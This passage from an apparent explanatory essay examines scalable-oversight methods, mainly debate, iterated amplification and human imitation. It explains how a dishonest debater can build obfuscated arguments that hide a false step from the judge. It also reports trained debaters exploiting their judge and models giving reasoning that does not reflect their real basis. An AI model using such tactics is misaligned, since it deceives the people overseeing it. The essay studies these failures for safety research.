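In the tree so far, a copy who suspected an error could look for it. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe arguments where looking for the error doesn't help. They had been testing debate with human debaters and judges, using physics problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track or a ball on a string. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. To qualify, judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning but get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

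Over time the researchers changed the rules to stop one dishonest tactic after another. When debaters were evasive, the researchers made them state explicit claims. When debaters changed what their words meant, the researchers let opponents question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. But they found no rule that stopped what they call *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which.

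Such arguments are fairly easy to make. To defend a false claim F, pick some statement A that is as likely to be true as false. Then claim two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can split each of the two claims into two more in a similar way, and can repeat this indefinitely. After ten layers there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and an opponent who picks one to attack has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

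The opponent may be certain that the conclusion is wrong without being able to tell which claim is false. Fast tests can show that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose a debater claims that a number which fails such a test is prime because it has no factors below some value X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without learning something about the factors, and for a large enough number no known method can do that in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find. They couldn't find anything similar that would expose the physics arguments as flawed.

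Honest arguments can look like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano examined two honest arguments that had about 30 nodes each, with less than half of the tree written out. An error in any of many nodes could have ruined the conclusion, and a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. A judge who is 96 per cent sure of each of 30 independent steps should give the whole argument only a 29 per cent chance of being right. A dishonest opponent can therefore say "there must be a mistake in there somewhere", just as an honest one would.

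Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a many-step argument only if random checks would find a flaw, either because it is short enough or because it stays correct unless many steps fail. They had hoped debate would do more, since an expert's reasons for a belief are often much shorter than any argument a layperson can check. The expert relies on concepts and experience the layperson lacks, and these may not help at all to find an error in an argument built without them.

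#### Why this affects amplification too

Debate and amplification handle the same tree differently. As Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), amplification gives every subtask to a model, while in debate two models propose answers and criticize each other's.

A tree of copies has no dishonest debater, but it can still fail in a similar way. In the comments on their post, Barnes said that the equivalent for amplification is a split that includes questions the model can't answer. H might choose such a split by accident. X then returns a plausible answer to each question, and H combines these answers into a wrong one.

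Suppose H learns that nine of the last ten comparable tunnels ran over budget, while the tree's answer is that this one will stay within budget. H has good reason to think there is an error, but each of the four reports on the ground, land prices, design changes and the contractor looks fine. If H asks about one of them, the answer rests on further reports that also look plausible. H could reject the result as suspicious, but would then have to reject many correct results that depend on equally long arguments. According to Barnes, nobody can always tell the good tree from the bad one without unpacking the whole tree.

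An ideal HCH could unpack everything, since it has as many copies as it needs. In the factoring example, it could give each possible factor to a different copy. The problem is much more serious for a trained X, which has to answer questions without running the tree.

Barnes planned to write a longer account of how obfuscated arguments affect amplification. In 2023 Wei Dai noted that it apparently hadn't appeared, and asked whether the problem was why research on debate and amplification seemed to have declined. Christiano replied that he didn't expect either method to scale indefinitely without major new ideas, and that obfuscated arguments were a big part of the reason. But he saw little sign yet that they were a practical problem for systems modestly more capable than people, and he doubted that they had changed many researchers' priorities. Leike had never expected the methods to scale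 indefinitely, and he didn't think the problem would hold up automated alignment research any time soon.

### The person as a random oracle

One way to avoid obfuscated arguments is to make the debaters write everything out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), from Google DeepMind, develops this idea. Its example is a language model that drafts a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions, but having experts read every draft closely during training would be too expensive.

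In the mathematical model, a set of instructions describes how to answer a question step by step. Some steps consult an *oracle*, a black box that represents a person's judgment. One AI model argues for an answer by writing out the complete reasoning, and its opponent looks for a faulty step. Either one, when honest, can win with a realistic amount of computation. The judge does far less work and consults the real person only a few times.

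Under the definition, if the correct answer is yes, the model that says so must win with probability at least c, whatever its opponent does. If the correct answer is no, the model that says yes must win with probability at most s, whatever it does. Because c is above one half and s is below it, repeating the debate makes the result as reliable as anyone wants. When the person's judgments aren't random and the full reasoning takes T steps, honest debaters must do work roughly proportional to T × log T. The number of questions the person must answer doesn't depend on T.

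Real people don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper also treats the case in which the oracle is random. The person says yes to each question with some fixed probability, independently each time, so the final answer is also yes with some probability. The theory requires that this final probability depend only mildly on the person's exact probabilities. If the probability of a yes changed by at most δ on every question, the probability of a final yes could change by at most Kδ, for some moderate number K.

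Suppose a debater claims that the person would say yes to some question 51 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 50. Detecting the difference with any confidence would take around 10,000 answers. If the reasoning magnified such differences, a debater could win with lies too small to catch. The condition ensures that small lies have small effects. The DeepMind researchers used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, to check their main theorem for random judgments.

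The theorem assumes that people's answers don't drift over time or depend on what they heard before, that no question can corrupt the people answering, and that the debaters can predict the answers. It also requires some reasoning, possibly very long, that careful human analysis could have judged correct, which is a version of the factored cognition hypothesis. The theorem treats people's judgments as correct by definition, so if they judge four separate risks more likely than the whole they make up, the debate will reproduce the inconsistency.

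Writing everything out takes extra work. A coding system, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works before the debate began, even if the opponent went on to question only one function.

### Arguments that can take some error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims as the debate proceeds, but changes the opponent's task. One model, the *prover*, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim, marks its probability as too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. In each round, the prover earns a reward if it correctly predicts how the estimator's new probabilities will conflict with the earlier one. In the last round, a person judges a small question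 directly.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, of which one is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. To benefit, the prover has to point to an estimate that is wrong by a lot, but it will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If it does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover no longer benefits from hiding the flaw, even though the flaw stays hidden.

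An honest prover can lose for the same reason, since the estimator can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. If the conclusion requires all ten subclaims, these small doubts add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The theory therefore needs a condition on how well an argument tolerates errors in its parts.

Start with the correct answers to all the subquestions of a claim. Now let errors occur at random, so that each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may occur together in any pattern. The split is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε and every such pattern,

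P(the combined answer changes) ≤ ρε.

The paper's example is whether most studies support a drug. Suppose that 8 of 12 do. If two of those eight really point the other way, the count becomes six to six, and there is no majority. If those two are chosen at random, each of the eight has a ¼ probability of being wrong, and the result is certain to change. Since 1 = 4 × ¼, the split is stable with ρ = 4. A larger majority would have a lower ρ.

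The condition also applies to the tree at the start. Suppose every claim has three subclaims, all of them in fact true, and there are four levels below the top. Suppose too that each answer on the bottom level is wrong 1 per cent of the time and that combining answers adds no further errors. The chance of a wrong answer at the top is then at most ρ⁴ per cent:

| What the combined answer requires | ρ | Chance of error at the top, at most |
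|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three subclaims | 1 | 1% |
| Any two of them | 1.5 | 5% |
| All three | 3 | 81% |

None of these limits assumes that errors are independent. The middle row also describes a vote among three copies, where ρ is above 1 because errors could always come in pairs. If they did, three copies that are each wrong 1 per cent of the time would produce a wrong majority 1.5 per cent of the time. So if nobody knows how the copies' errors are related, voting is not guaranteed to reduce errors. Choosing arguments that don't need every part to be right is a more dependable protection.

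#### What the theorems prove

The main theorem says that in a debate with d levels, a prover that can answer every subquestion it raises and whose splits are ρ-stable can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by being honest, whatever the estimator does. It also says that for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of its answers that are correct. With ρ = 1.5 and four levels, an honest prover gets at least 0.13 on average, while one that is right 60 per cent of the time gets at most about 0.08 against such an estimator. With ρ = 3, these figures fall to 0.004 and 0.0025, so distinguishing the two provers in training would take far more debates.

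A second theorem describes where training should end up if the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator gives its best response. At such a point, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly, provided it can almost always find a stable way to split a question into subquestions it can answer.

Only the honest prover needs stability. If there is no stable split, the prover loses even when it is right, so the method rejects some true answers but doesn't reward false ones. It therefore gives little help with long chains of reasoning in which every step is essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a program could check mathematical proofs, which often have this form, and that debate could be used for questions where people weigh many pieces of uncertain evidence.

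The paper's first version defined stability through conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the others), and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error and joined as co-authors on the July 2026 revision, which uses the separate probability of each subclaim instead.

The theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists and isn't much larger than the prover, but the proof constructs it using the true answers. Developers don't have those answers, so they have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator as good. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per split, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so it doesn't apply to any particular answer. The person in the last round is again treated as an oracle,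 and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the unsolved problems.

In an online discussion of the result, one participant doubted that it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. Another thought it should, because such arguments no longer help a dishonest prover, though they may still keep an honest one from winning.

Work on both problems continued in 2026. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single prover and no opponent, for computations that consult human judgment. The 2023 paper had required competing models because classic theorems about single provers fail once a computation depends on a black box. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, a research update from July 2026, reports that models trained in debates made more accurate proposals but also exploited the judge. Wentworth's argument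 would lead one to expect this exploitation when success depends on convincing somebody.

How often real arguments are stable is an open question that also matters for HCH. In prover-estimator debate, training rewards the prover for finding a stable split. In iterated amplification, H chooses the split, and nothing in the method rewards H for choosing one that tolerates errors. Saunders's safety team could address this in its manual, for example by telling copies to look for several separate reasons to believe an answer before relying on a chain of steps that all have to hold. For the tunnel, a copy might compare the sum of the four risks with the record of similar projects, and would at least learn that the two disagree.

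## Whether a learned imitation can stand in for the human

Most of the answers X learns from involve H', the imitation of H, rather than H. If H' accepts a cost estimate that H would have questioned, X learns to give answers based on that estimate, and H will probably never see the transcript.

The alignment rationale therefore applies to X only if H' does what H would do on the questions that come up in the tree. Many of these are odd fragments of larger questions, and no one has ever been asked them. Yudkowsky argued that an imitation can pass for the person and still differ in a dangerous way, so it matters how closely models match people and where they differ.

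### Imitating a program

In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained X on five tasks, each about a large set of facts, such as the connections in a network of 64 points. H' had simple behavior to imitate, because H could look up single facts and asked X for everything else.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k rounds of a fixed shuffle? | Ask about half the rounds, twice | 7,000 |
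| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Look up the definition, then ask for the values it uses | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all entries matching a pattern like 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Put 0 and then 1 in place of the first star, and add the two results | 10,000 |
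| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first stop, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

Iterated amplification came close to the accuracy of a model trained on tens of millions of correct answers, but it needed modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. X was always a little less accurate than the team it learned from. The team did slightly worse on problems of a given depth than X did on problems one level shallower, because the team needed several correct answers from X at once.

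A hand-written program played H, so the experiments showed nothing about people, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, or about whether a model could learn "messy real world decompositions". It would be convenient if a person, like the program, followed the same short rules every time and returned a question mark whenever X's answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. The designers also chose the pool of training questions so that every subquestion was reasonably likely to come up in it, which would be hard to arrange for transit planning.

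### Predicting what people choose

Christiano and colleagues expected that imitating H on realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model. Psychologists have since tested how well such models predict people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues adapted Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. In a typical experiment, someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees how many points each choice earns. The researchers trained the model, called Centaur, on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest.

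On average, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 56 per cent for the original Llama and about 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. These percentages are converted from the published scores. Centaur also did better than Llama when the story used to present a task changed from spaceships to magic carpets, when there was a third slot machine, and on logic questions, which the researchers had kept out of its training.

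In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. They took the four tasks on which it did best and changed the text it received. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order always to press J, or deleted everything except the keys the participant had pressed. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks without instructions or with the false ones, and on two tasks with only the keys. It did worse than with the full text, so it was using some of the context, but Liu and Ding conclude that much of its success comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Xie and Zhu had already raised this possibility in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*.

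The order to press J is the weakest of these tests. A record of someone repeatedly pressing other keys is evidence that they aren't following the order, and a good predictor should use that evidence. The result with only the keys is harder to dismiss, and it is a particular concern for Saunders's manual, which works by changing H's instructions. A person can follow a new rule the same day, but an H' that mostly continues the pattern of old transcripts would keep splitting questions the old way until it had been given many new transcripts.

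### Predicting one person

The only information Centaur is given about a participant is their earlier choices in the same experiment. Binz and colleagues say that their data still neglect individual differences. This may not matter for estimating construction costs, where any competent person's approach would do. But when a copy weighs the interests of commuters against those of outlying districts, its answer is meant to reflect H's values rather than an average of other people's.

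*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to simulate particular individuals. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, on subjects from their life story to their views on policing. A language model then received the transcript and answered questions as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behavior, the model matched the person's answer 69 per cent of the time. The participants repeated only 81 per cent of their own answers two weeks later, so the researchers reported the model as 85 per cent as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers.

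This way of scoring makes sense, because nobody can predict answers that people change at random, but it makes the simulation look closer to the person than it is. In a later revision, Park and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and gave it survey answers as well as the interview. The simulation matched 72.8 per cent of a person's answers, and the person matched 79.5 per cent of their own two weeks later, which gives the simulation a score of 92 per cent. Always guessing the most common answer would match 59.3 per cent, for a score of 75 per cent. The simulation covered about two thirds of the distance between that guess and the person's own consistency.

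With only the interview to work from, the newer model made little difference, matching 69.4 per cent of the answers. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, because the participants' own consistency also differs between them. More information about the person helped more, which suggests that making H' smarter won't by itself make it a closer copy of H.

A simulation built this way is often called a *digital twin*. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a public dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions each. It reports that twins built from this data were 88 per cent as accurate at predicting people's answers as the people were at repeating them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article. The researchers scored accuracy by how close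 the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 would score 0.833.

| What the twin was based on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model with the person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

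A model given no information about the person achieved nearly nine tenths of the twins' improvement over random answers. The 500 answers helped predict who would answer higher or lower than others, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.2. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins relied on stereotypes and behaved more rationally than the people they represented.

Park and colleagues also found that the model tended toward generic answers when it had only demographic facts. Its answers agreed with those of a model that knew nothing about the person 75 per cent of the time, and with the person's own answers 61 per cent of the time. With the interview and survey, its answers agreed with the person's more often (73 per cent) than with the generic model's (64 per cent).

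The two projects' different questions may partly explain their different results. The General Social Survey's questions cover attitudes and circumstances like those people had already described, whereas Peng and colleagues used new material. When Park and colleagues had people divide real money in five economic games, the extra information didn't help their simulations either. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting the group average for everyone. Personal information seems to be most useful for questions close to those the person has already answered, but a tree produces many questions that are not close to them.

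If H is a trained team, as Christiano suggested, H' has an easier job in one respect, because it needs to learn the team's shared practice rather than a whole personality from an interview. It would also learn from transcripts of the actual work. These studies therefore don't measure how well H' would do, but they show that a model can have high average accuracy while capturing little of the individual.

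### Copying how somebody splits a question

H' has to predict which subquestion H would ask next and what H would write after reading the reply. None of these studies scored such predictions. Their participants pressed keys, picked survey options or divided money. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) observes that benchmarks for digital twins mainly test whether they predict held-out answers or reproduce patterns of behavior. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls the result from the two-hour interviews the strongest evidence so far that a model can match a particular person. It also calls this evidence deliberately narrow, because it compares recorded answers and doesn't test the simulation in conversation or over time.

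*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), a University of Chicago study, comes closer. It sorts each person's past answers into three profiles, covering their background, their preferences and their "decision procedure", meaning how they approach choices. It then tests whether the profiles help a model predict 100 people's answers to new questions. But it still measures success by the answers, and a model can predict that someone will prefer the cheaper design without predicting that they would first ask about the tunnel.

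The 2018 experiments tested whether a model can copy a way of splitting questions, but the model was copying a program. The newer studies tested imitation of humans but didn't look at splitting. Iterated amplification needs evidence on whether a model can copy the way a human splits questions, and such a test would be hard to score. H probably wouldn't word a subquestion the same way twice, so a different wording can't automatically count as an error. But H may put the risk of an overrun at 30 or 60 per cent depending on how the question is split, so an H' that asks different but equally sensible subquestions could change the result. A fair test would have H work through the same questions twice, some weeks apart, to see how much the final answers change, and then compare that with how much they change when H' replaces H.

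*Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticizes Centaur as a model of behavior without cognition, since Centaur includes no mechanism for how people think. The lack of a mechanism hardly matters when H' handles a single familiar question. If H' produces the same subquestions and answer as H, X is trained on the same target. The mechanism matters more when a question is unlike anything in the transcripts. A model that reasons much as H does may still agree with H on such a question, but there is little reason to expect this of a model that has learned surface patterns.

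### Questions too rare to learn

Suppose H' answers ten million questions during training and agrees with H on 99.9 per cent of them. The 10,000 disagreements might be harmless slips about maintenance costs, or they might include every question in which a subanswer includes advice to hand the rest of the work to some unfamiliar program. If one question in a million is of this kind, there will be about ten, and failing all of them lowers the agreement rate by only 0.0001 percentage points.

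H' would have almost no chance to learn what H does in these cases. The 2018 experiments called H at most 24,000 times, and that many randomly drawn questions would have about a 2 per cent chance of including even one such case. H' would have to work out the right response from H's behavior on other questions.

Models can do this to some extent. Park and colleagues found that the interviews directly answered about 10% of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about another 40%. For the remaining half, the model had to rely on general knowledge about people. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested twins on 30 new people and 20 new products at once, and concluded that what they had learned carried over within the pricing task, but did not claim this for other kinds of question. Rare questions in a tree may differ from common ones much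 more than one product differs from another.

### Answers that keep changing

H' can also become a less accurate imitation of H as X changes. Suppose X's early nonsense answers rarely contain specific numbers, and H' learns that H uses answers that do. Later, X begins to give specific numbers that are wrong. H would ask where they came from, but H' uses them. X then trains on the result and gives more wrong numbers.

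Christiano and colleagues retrained H' throughout and also had it work with a running average of recent versions of X instead of the newest one, so that the answers it received changed more gradually. Early tests suggested that this made training more stable. However, averaging only delays the change in X's answers, and their H was a program that could respond to new answers at any time at almost no expense.

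Drift can also start with H' itself, because each subquestion it asks affects the replies it has to handle next. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* why a good predictor may fail here. A person might choose one slot machine 55 times, notice that it has stopped paying, and choose a second machine the next 45 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, but if it has to play by itself, it stays with the first machine forever.

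Namazova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Centaur. In their game, one machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the rates switched after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did. But when it had to continue from its own choices, it adapted to the switch less well than Llama, and in some runs it never adapted. It also made many more errors than people do in a card-sorting test where the rule changes without warning.

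The evidence from another slot-machine task conflicts. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play from its own choices and found that it scored about as well as people (54.1 points on average against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues compared how often it made the best choice as the game went on and found that, unlike people, it didn't explore more when it had longer to benefit, so it can evidently get a similar total score while playing differently.

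*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that AI agents used Centaur's simulated choices to develop theories of how people decide, and that such theories can generalize to real people. But a theory of average behavior can still hold when individual simulated participants make odd choices, whereas in a tree the next node has to answer any odd subquestion it is given.

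### When the text looks machine-written

A language model predicts how a text will continue, and its prediction depends on who seems to be writing the text. H' is supposed to write what H would write, but if a transcript looks as though a machine wrote it, H' may instead predict what a machine would write next.

Suppose H' initially assigns a 99 per cent probability to the writer being H, and the text then includes a phrase that is 200 times as common in machine-written text as in H's. The odds change from 99 to 1 in favor of H to about 2 to 1 in favor of a machine. The new guess would be correct, since no person writes anything when H' and X work by themselves. The next sentence H' produces may then sound even more like a machine and strengthen the guess. At worst, H' would predict the words of a capable AI with its own aims, and X would learn from them.

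The transcripts from H offer some protection, because they show a person writing after X's answers, and H' learns to predict this. But H also wrote the earlier subquestions in those transcripts, whereas H' writes them in the transcripts used to train X, and its subquestions may have small oddities. The experiments with Centaur and digital twins didn't test for this problem, so it remains theoretical. Unlike the trouble with rare questions, it could get worse as models improve, because a better predictor is better at telling who wrote something.

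### What it costs to keep asking H

The simplest remedy is to keep sampling H's work until training ends, as the 2018 algorithm does. Developers could also have H take over transcripts that H' has begun. The training data for H' would then include a person's responses to the latest version of X and a person's continuations of text that H' generated.

The 2018 experiments needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. At five minutes each, those calls would take a person 500 to 2,000 hours. If each call took a working day, as in the larger versions of HCH, they would take 24 to 96 years at 250 working days a year. Realistic tasks would probably take more human time.

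Random samples are also better for measuring the average than for finding exceptions. If H checks 3,000 answers and finds nothing wrong, developers can be about 95 per cent confident that H' errs on fewer than one question in a thousand. That still allows almost 10,000 errors in ten million questions, and the result applies only to the version of X that produced the answers. H's own inconsistency makes checking harder still. If H would repeat only 80 per cent of the answers, as with the survey questions, it takes about 6,400 comparisons to detect that H' agrees with H one percentage point less often than H agrees with itself.

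Another remedy is for H' to consult H when its confidence is low. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which digital twins filled in surveys for online workers but referred a question to the worker whenever the model's confidence was 75 per cent or lower. The twins referred 48.9 per cent of the questions, and their own answers to the rest were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. At the same rate, ten million questions would bring H nearly five million, or about 200 years of full-time work at five minutes each. An H' trained on H's own transcripts should need to consult H less often, but a stricter threshold would increase the number of referrals again.

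The twins' confidence was the probability that the model gave to its own answer, so a confidently wrong answer never triggers a question to the human. Comparing several predictors and consulting H where they disagree would catch some of these cases. Yudkowsky's estimate of 38,000 years for a scheme of this kind assumed predictors that deceive on purpose, and unintentional mistakes should take much less time to find. Predictors that learned from the same transcripts may still make the same mistakes, particularly on questions that none of the transcripts cover.

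Developers could save H's time for questions where an error would do the most damage, such as those about values or about handing control to another program. But unless people read all ten million questions, another model would have to pick these out, and it could also miss the unusual ones.

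## Whether an algorithm or a model trained for results can do the splitting

Imitating H takes a lot of a person's time and may still fail on rare questions. Developers can avoid both problems if they instead write a fixed rule for splitting tasks, as Christiano and colleagues did for their toy experiments, or train a model on results and let it find its own way to split them. Many systems now work in one of these ways, and some do much better than a single model. Whether the alignment rationale still applies to a system depends on what splits the task, what combines the answers and what the training rewards.

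### A fixed rule for cutting up novels

OpenAI tried a simplified form of iterated amplification on whole books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), a program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), and GPT-3 summarized each passage. The program then joined these summaries, 10 to 13 at a time, for GPT-3 to summarize again, and this continued until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages and usually needed four levels. GPT-3 was also given earlier summaries from the same level as context for the story so far.

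People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which above the lowest level was other summaries rather than the book. If a lower summary wrongly reported a death, a higher one that repeated the error could still get full marks. Judging summaries this way saved a lot of time, because a person took over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it, together more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

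For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which were not in GPT-3's training data, and rated the summaries. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and just over 15 per cent scored 5. On average, summaries written by people were still much better. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

Summaries of whole books were rated lower than summaries at any single level of the tree, because errors from every level ended up in the final summary. More training on the higher levels didn't fix this. A model trained only on the first dozen or so passages and their joint summary did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last model trained on the whole tree was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues couldn't fully explain this. One possible reason is that the people comparing summaries agreed less often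 when the lower summaries were incoherent, so the training signal was poorest near the top.

Other mistakes came from the splitting itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that the method would miss resentment that builds up through many details, each too minor to mention in a chapter summary. The program placed its cuts partly at random, and moving them considerably changed the same model's summary of the same book, just as people's answers change when a question is divided differently.

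The experiment is good evidence that people can help train a model on a task without seeing the whole of it. It is much weaker evidence about HCH, because nobody had to decide how to split anything. Cutting by length works for summaries because a summary of summaries is still roughly a summary. A city could not use a rule of this kind to work out that it should ask about the ground under a tunnel. Wu and colleagues left open whether a model could learn to split hard real-world tasks. They also didn't test distillation of the whole task, because they didn't train a single model to summarize a book in one go.

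### Debugging a model's steps

Ought had software developers do the splitting. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how a developer writes a short program that calls a language model several times, then improves it step by step. One task was to identify the placebo used in a clinical trial. A simple program has the model find the relevant section of the paper and then extract the answer. When the answer is wrong, the developer checks a record of every call to see whether the model found the wrong section or misread the right one, then changes that step. For example, the developer might have the model list all the experiments in the paper and say whether each used a placebo.

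On papers the developers had set aside for testing, this raised accuracy on the placebo task from 25 to 65 per cent. Accuracy rose from 53 to 70 per cent for judging how well participants had kept to a treatment, and from 38 to 69 per cent for answering questions about language-processing papers. The splits helped mostly by making it easier for the model to use long texts.

A person understood and chose every split here, which is close to what Saunders wanted from a manual. But the developers always had the correct answers, so they could tell from a wrong final answer that some step needed repair, and from a higher score that the repair had worked. The transit plan has no known correct answer to check against. A team could debug its rules on questions with known answers and then use them on others, but this would work only to the extent that the questions are alike.

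Combining answers is a separate difficulty. Reppert and colleagues cite a study by Press and others that looked at questions where a language model had answered every subquestion correctly. The model still got the original question wrong about 40 per cent of the time. (Writing out the reasoning reduced this figure.)

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

One reason to have a model split questions is that people can then read its steps. This helps only if the model uses those steps to reach its answer. A model may write a plausible explanation but reach its answer another way.

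Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this at Anthropic with 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. They compared three methods. In *chain of thought*, the model reasons step by step in a single text. In the second, it writes and answers subquestions, also in a single text. In *factored decomposition*, each subquestion goes to a fresh copy of the model that is given nothing else, much as in HCH.

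The researchers measured *faithfulness*, or how well the written reasoning reflects the real basis for the answer, by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. If the answer hardly changes, the model wasn't relying on what it wrote. They also added misleading cues, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, and measured how much accuracy changed.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Factored decomposition |
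|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with misleading cues, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The last row is the most interesting for HCH. Writing subquestions in a single text made the model more vulnerable to misleading cues than ordinary reasoning did, but giving each subquestion to a separate copy made it much less vulnerable. This is presumably because a copy asked only how many people were in Guster isn't shown which answer the user prefers. Isolation lowered accuracy by about four points, but accuracy was still two points higher than when the model had seen worked examples and answered without reasoning.

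This supports one feature of HCH, but it doesn't show that the model chose its subquestions for good reasons, or how each copy arrived at its answer. People also influenced the splitting. The researchers gave the model 14 worked examples, some of which they had edited by hand, and revised these examples when the model wrote subquestions that made no sense in isolation. The model was imitating demonstrations that people had approved, which makes it the closest of these systems to H', but nobody compared its subquestions with the ones a particular person would have asked.

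### Models that write their own subquestions

More recent systems leave nearly all of the splitting to the model. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep a long text outside the model. At first, the model receives only details such as the text's length and opening words. It then writes code to search the text or cut it up, and the code can send pieces to other copies of the model, or to a smaller model, with a question about each. The code receives the replies as data it can process, so a few lines of code can send thousands of questions.

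In the main tests, GPT-5 wrote the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the subquestions. Scores are out of 100:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code but no subquestions | One level of subquestions | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a software project | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Research questions with 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Classifying and counting the entries in a long list | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
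| Finding pairs of entries that meet a condition | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the research questions because the documents were far too long for it to read at once. Most of the gain in the first two rows came from searching the text with code, and subquestions added only three or four points. Subquestions helped much more with the lists, where the answer depends on nearly every entry and a keyword search isn't enough. They can also lower scores. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, fell from 66 on the software questions without subquestions to 44 with three levels of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's frequent coding errors, which also occurred in the copies it called.

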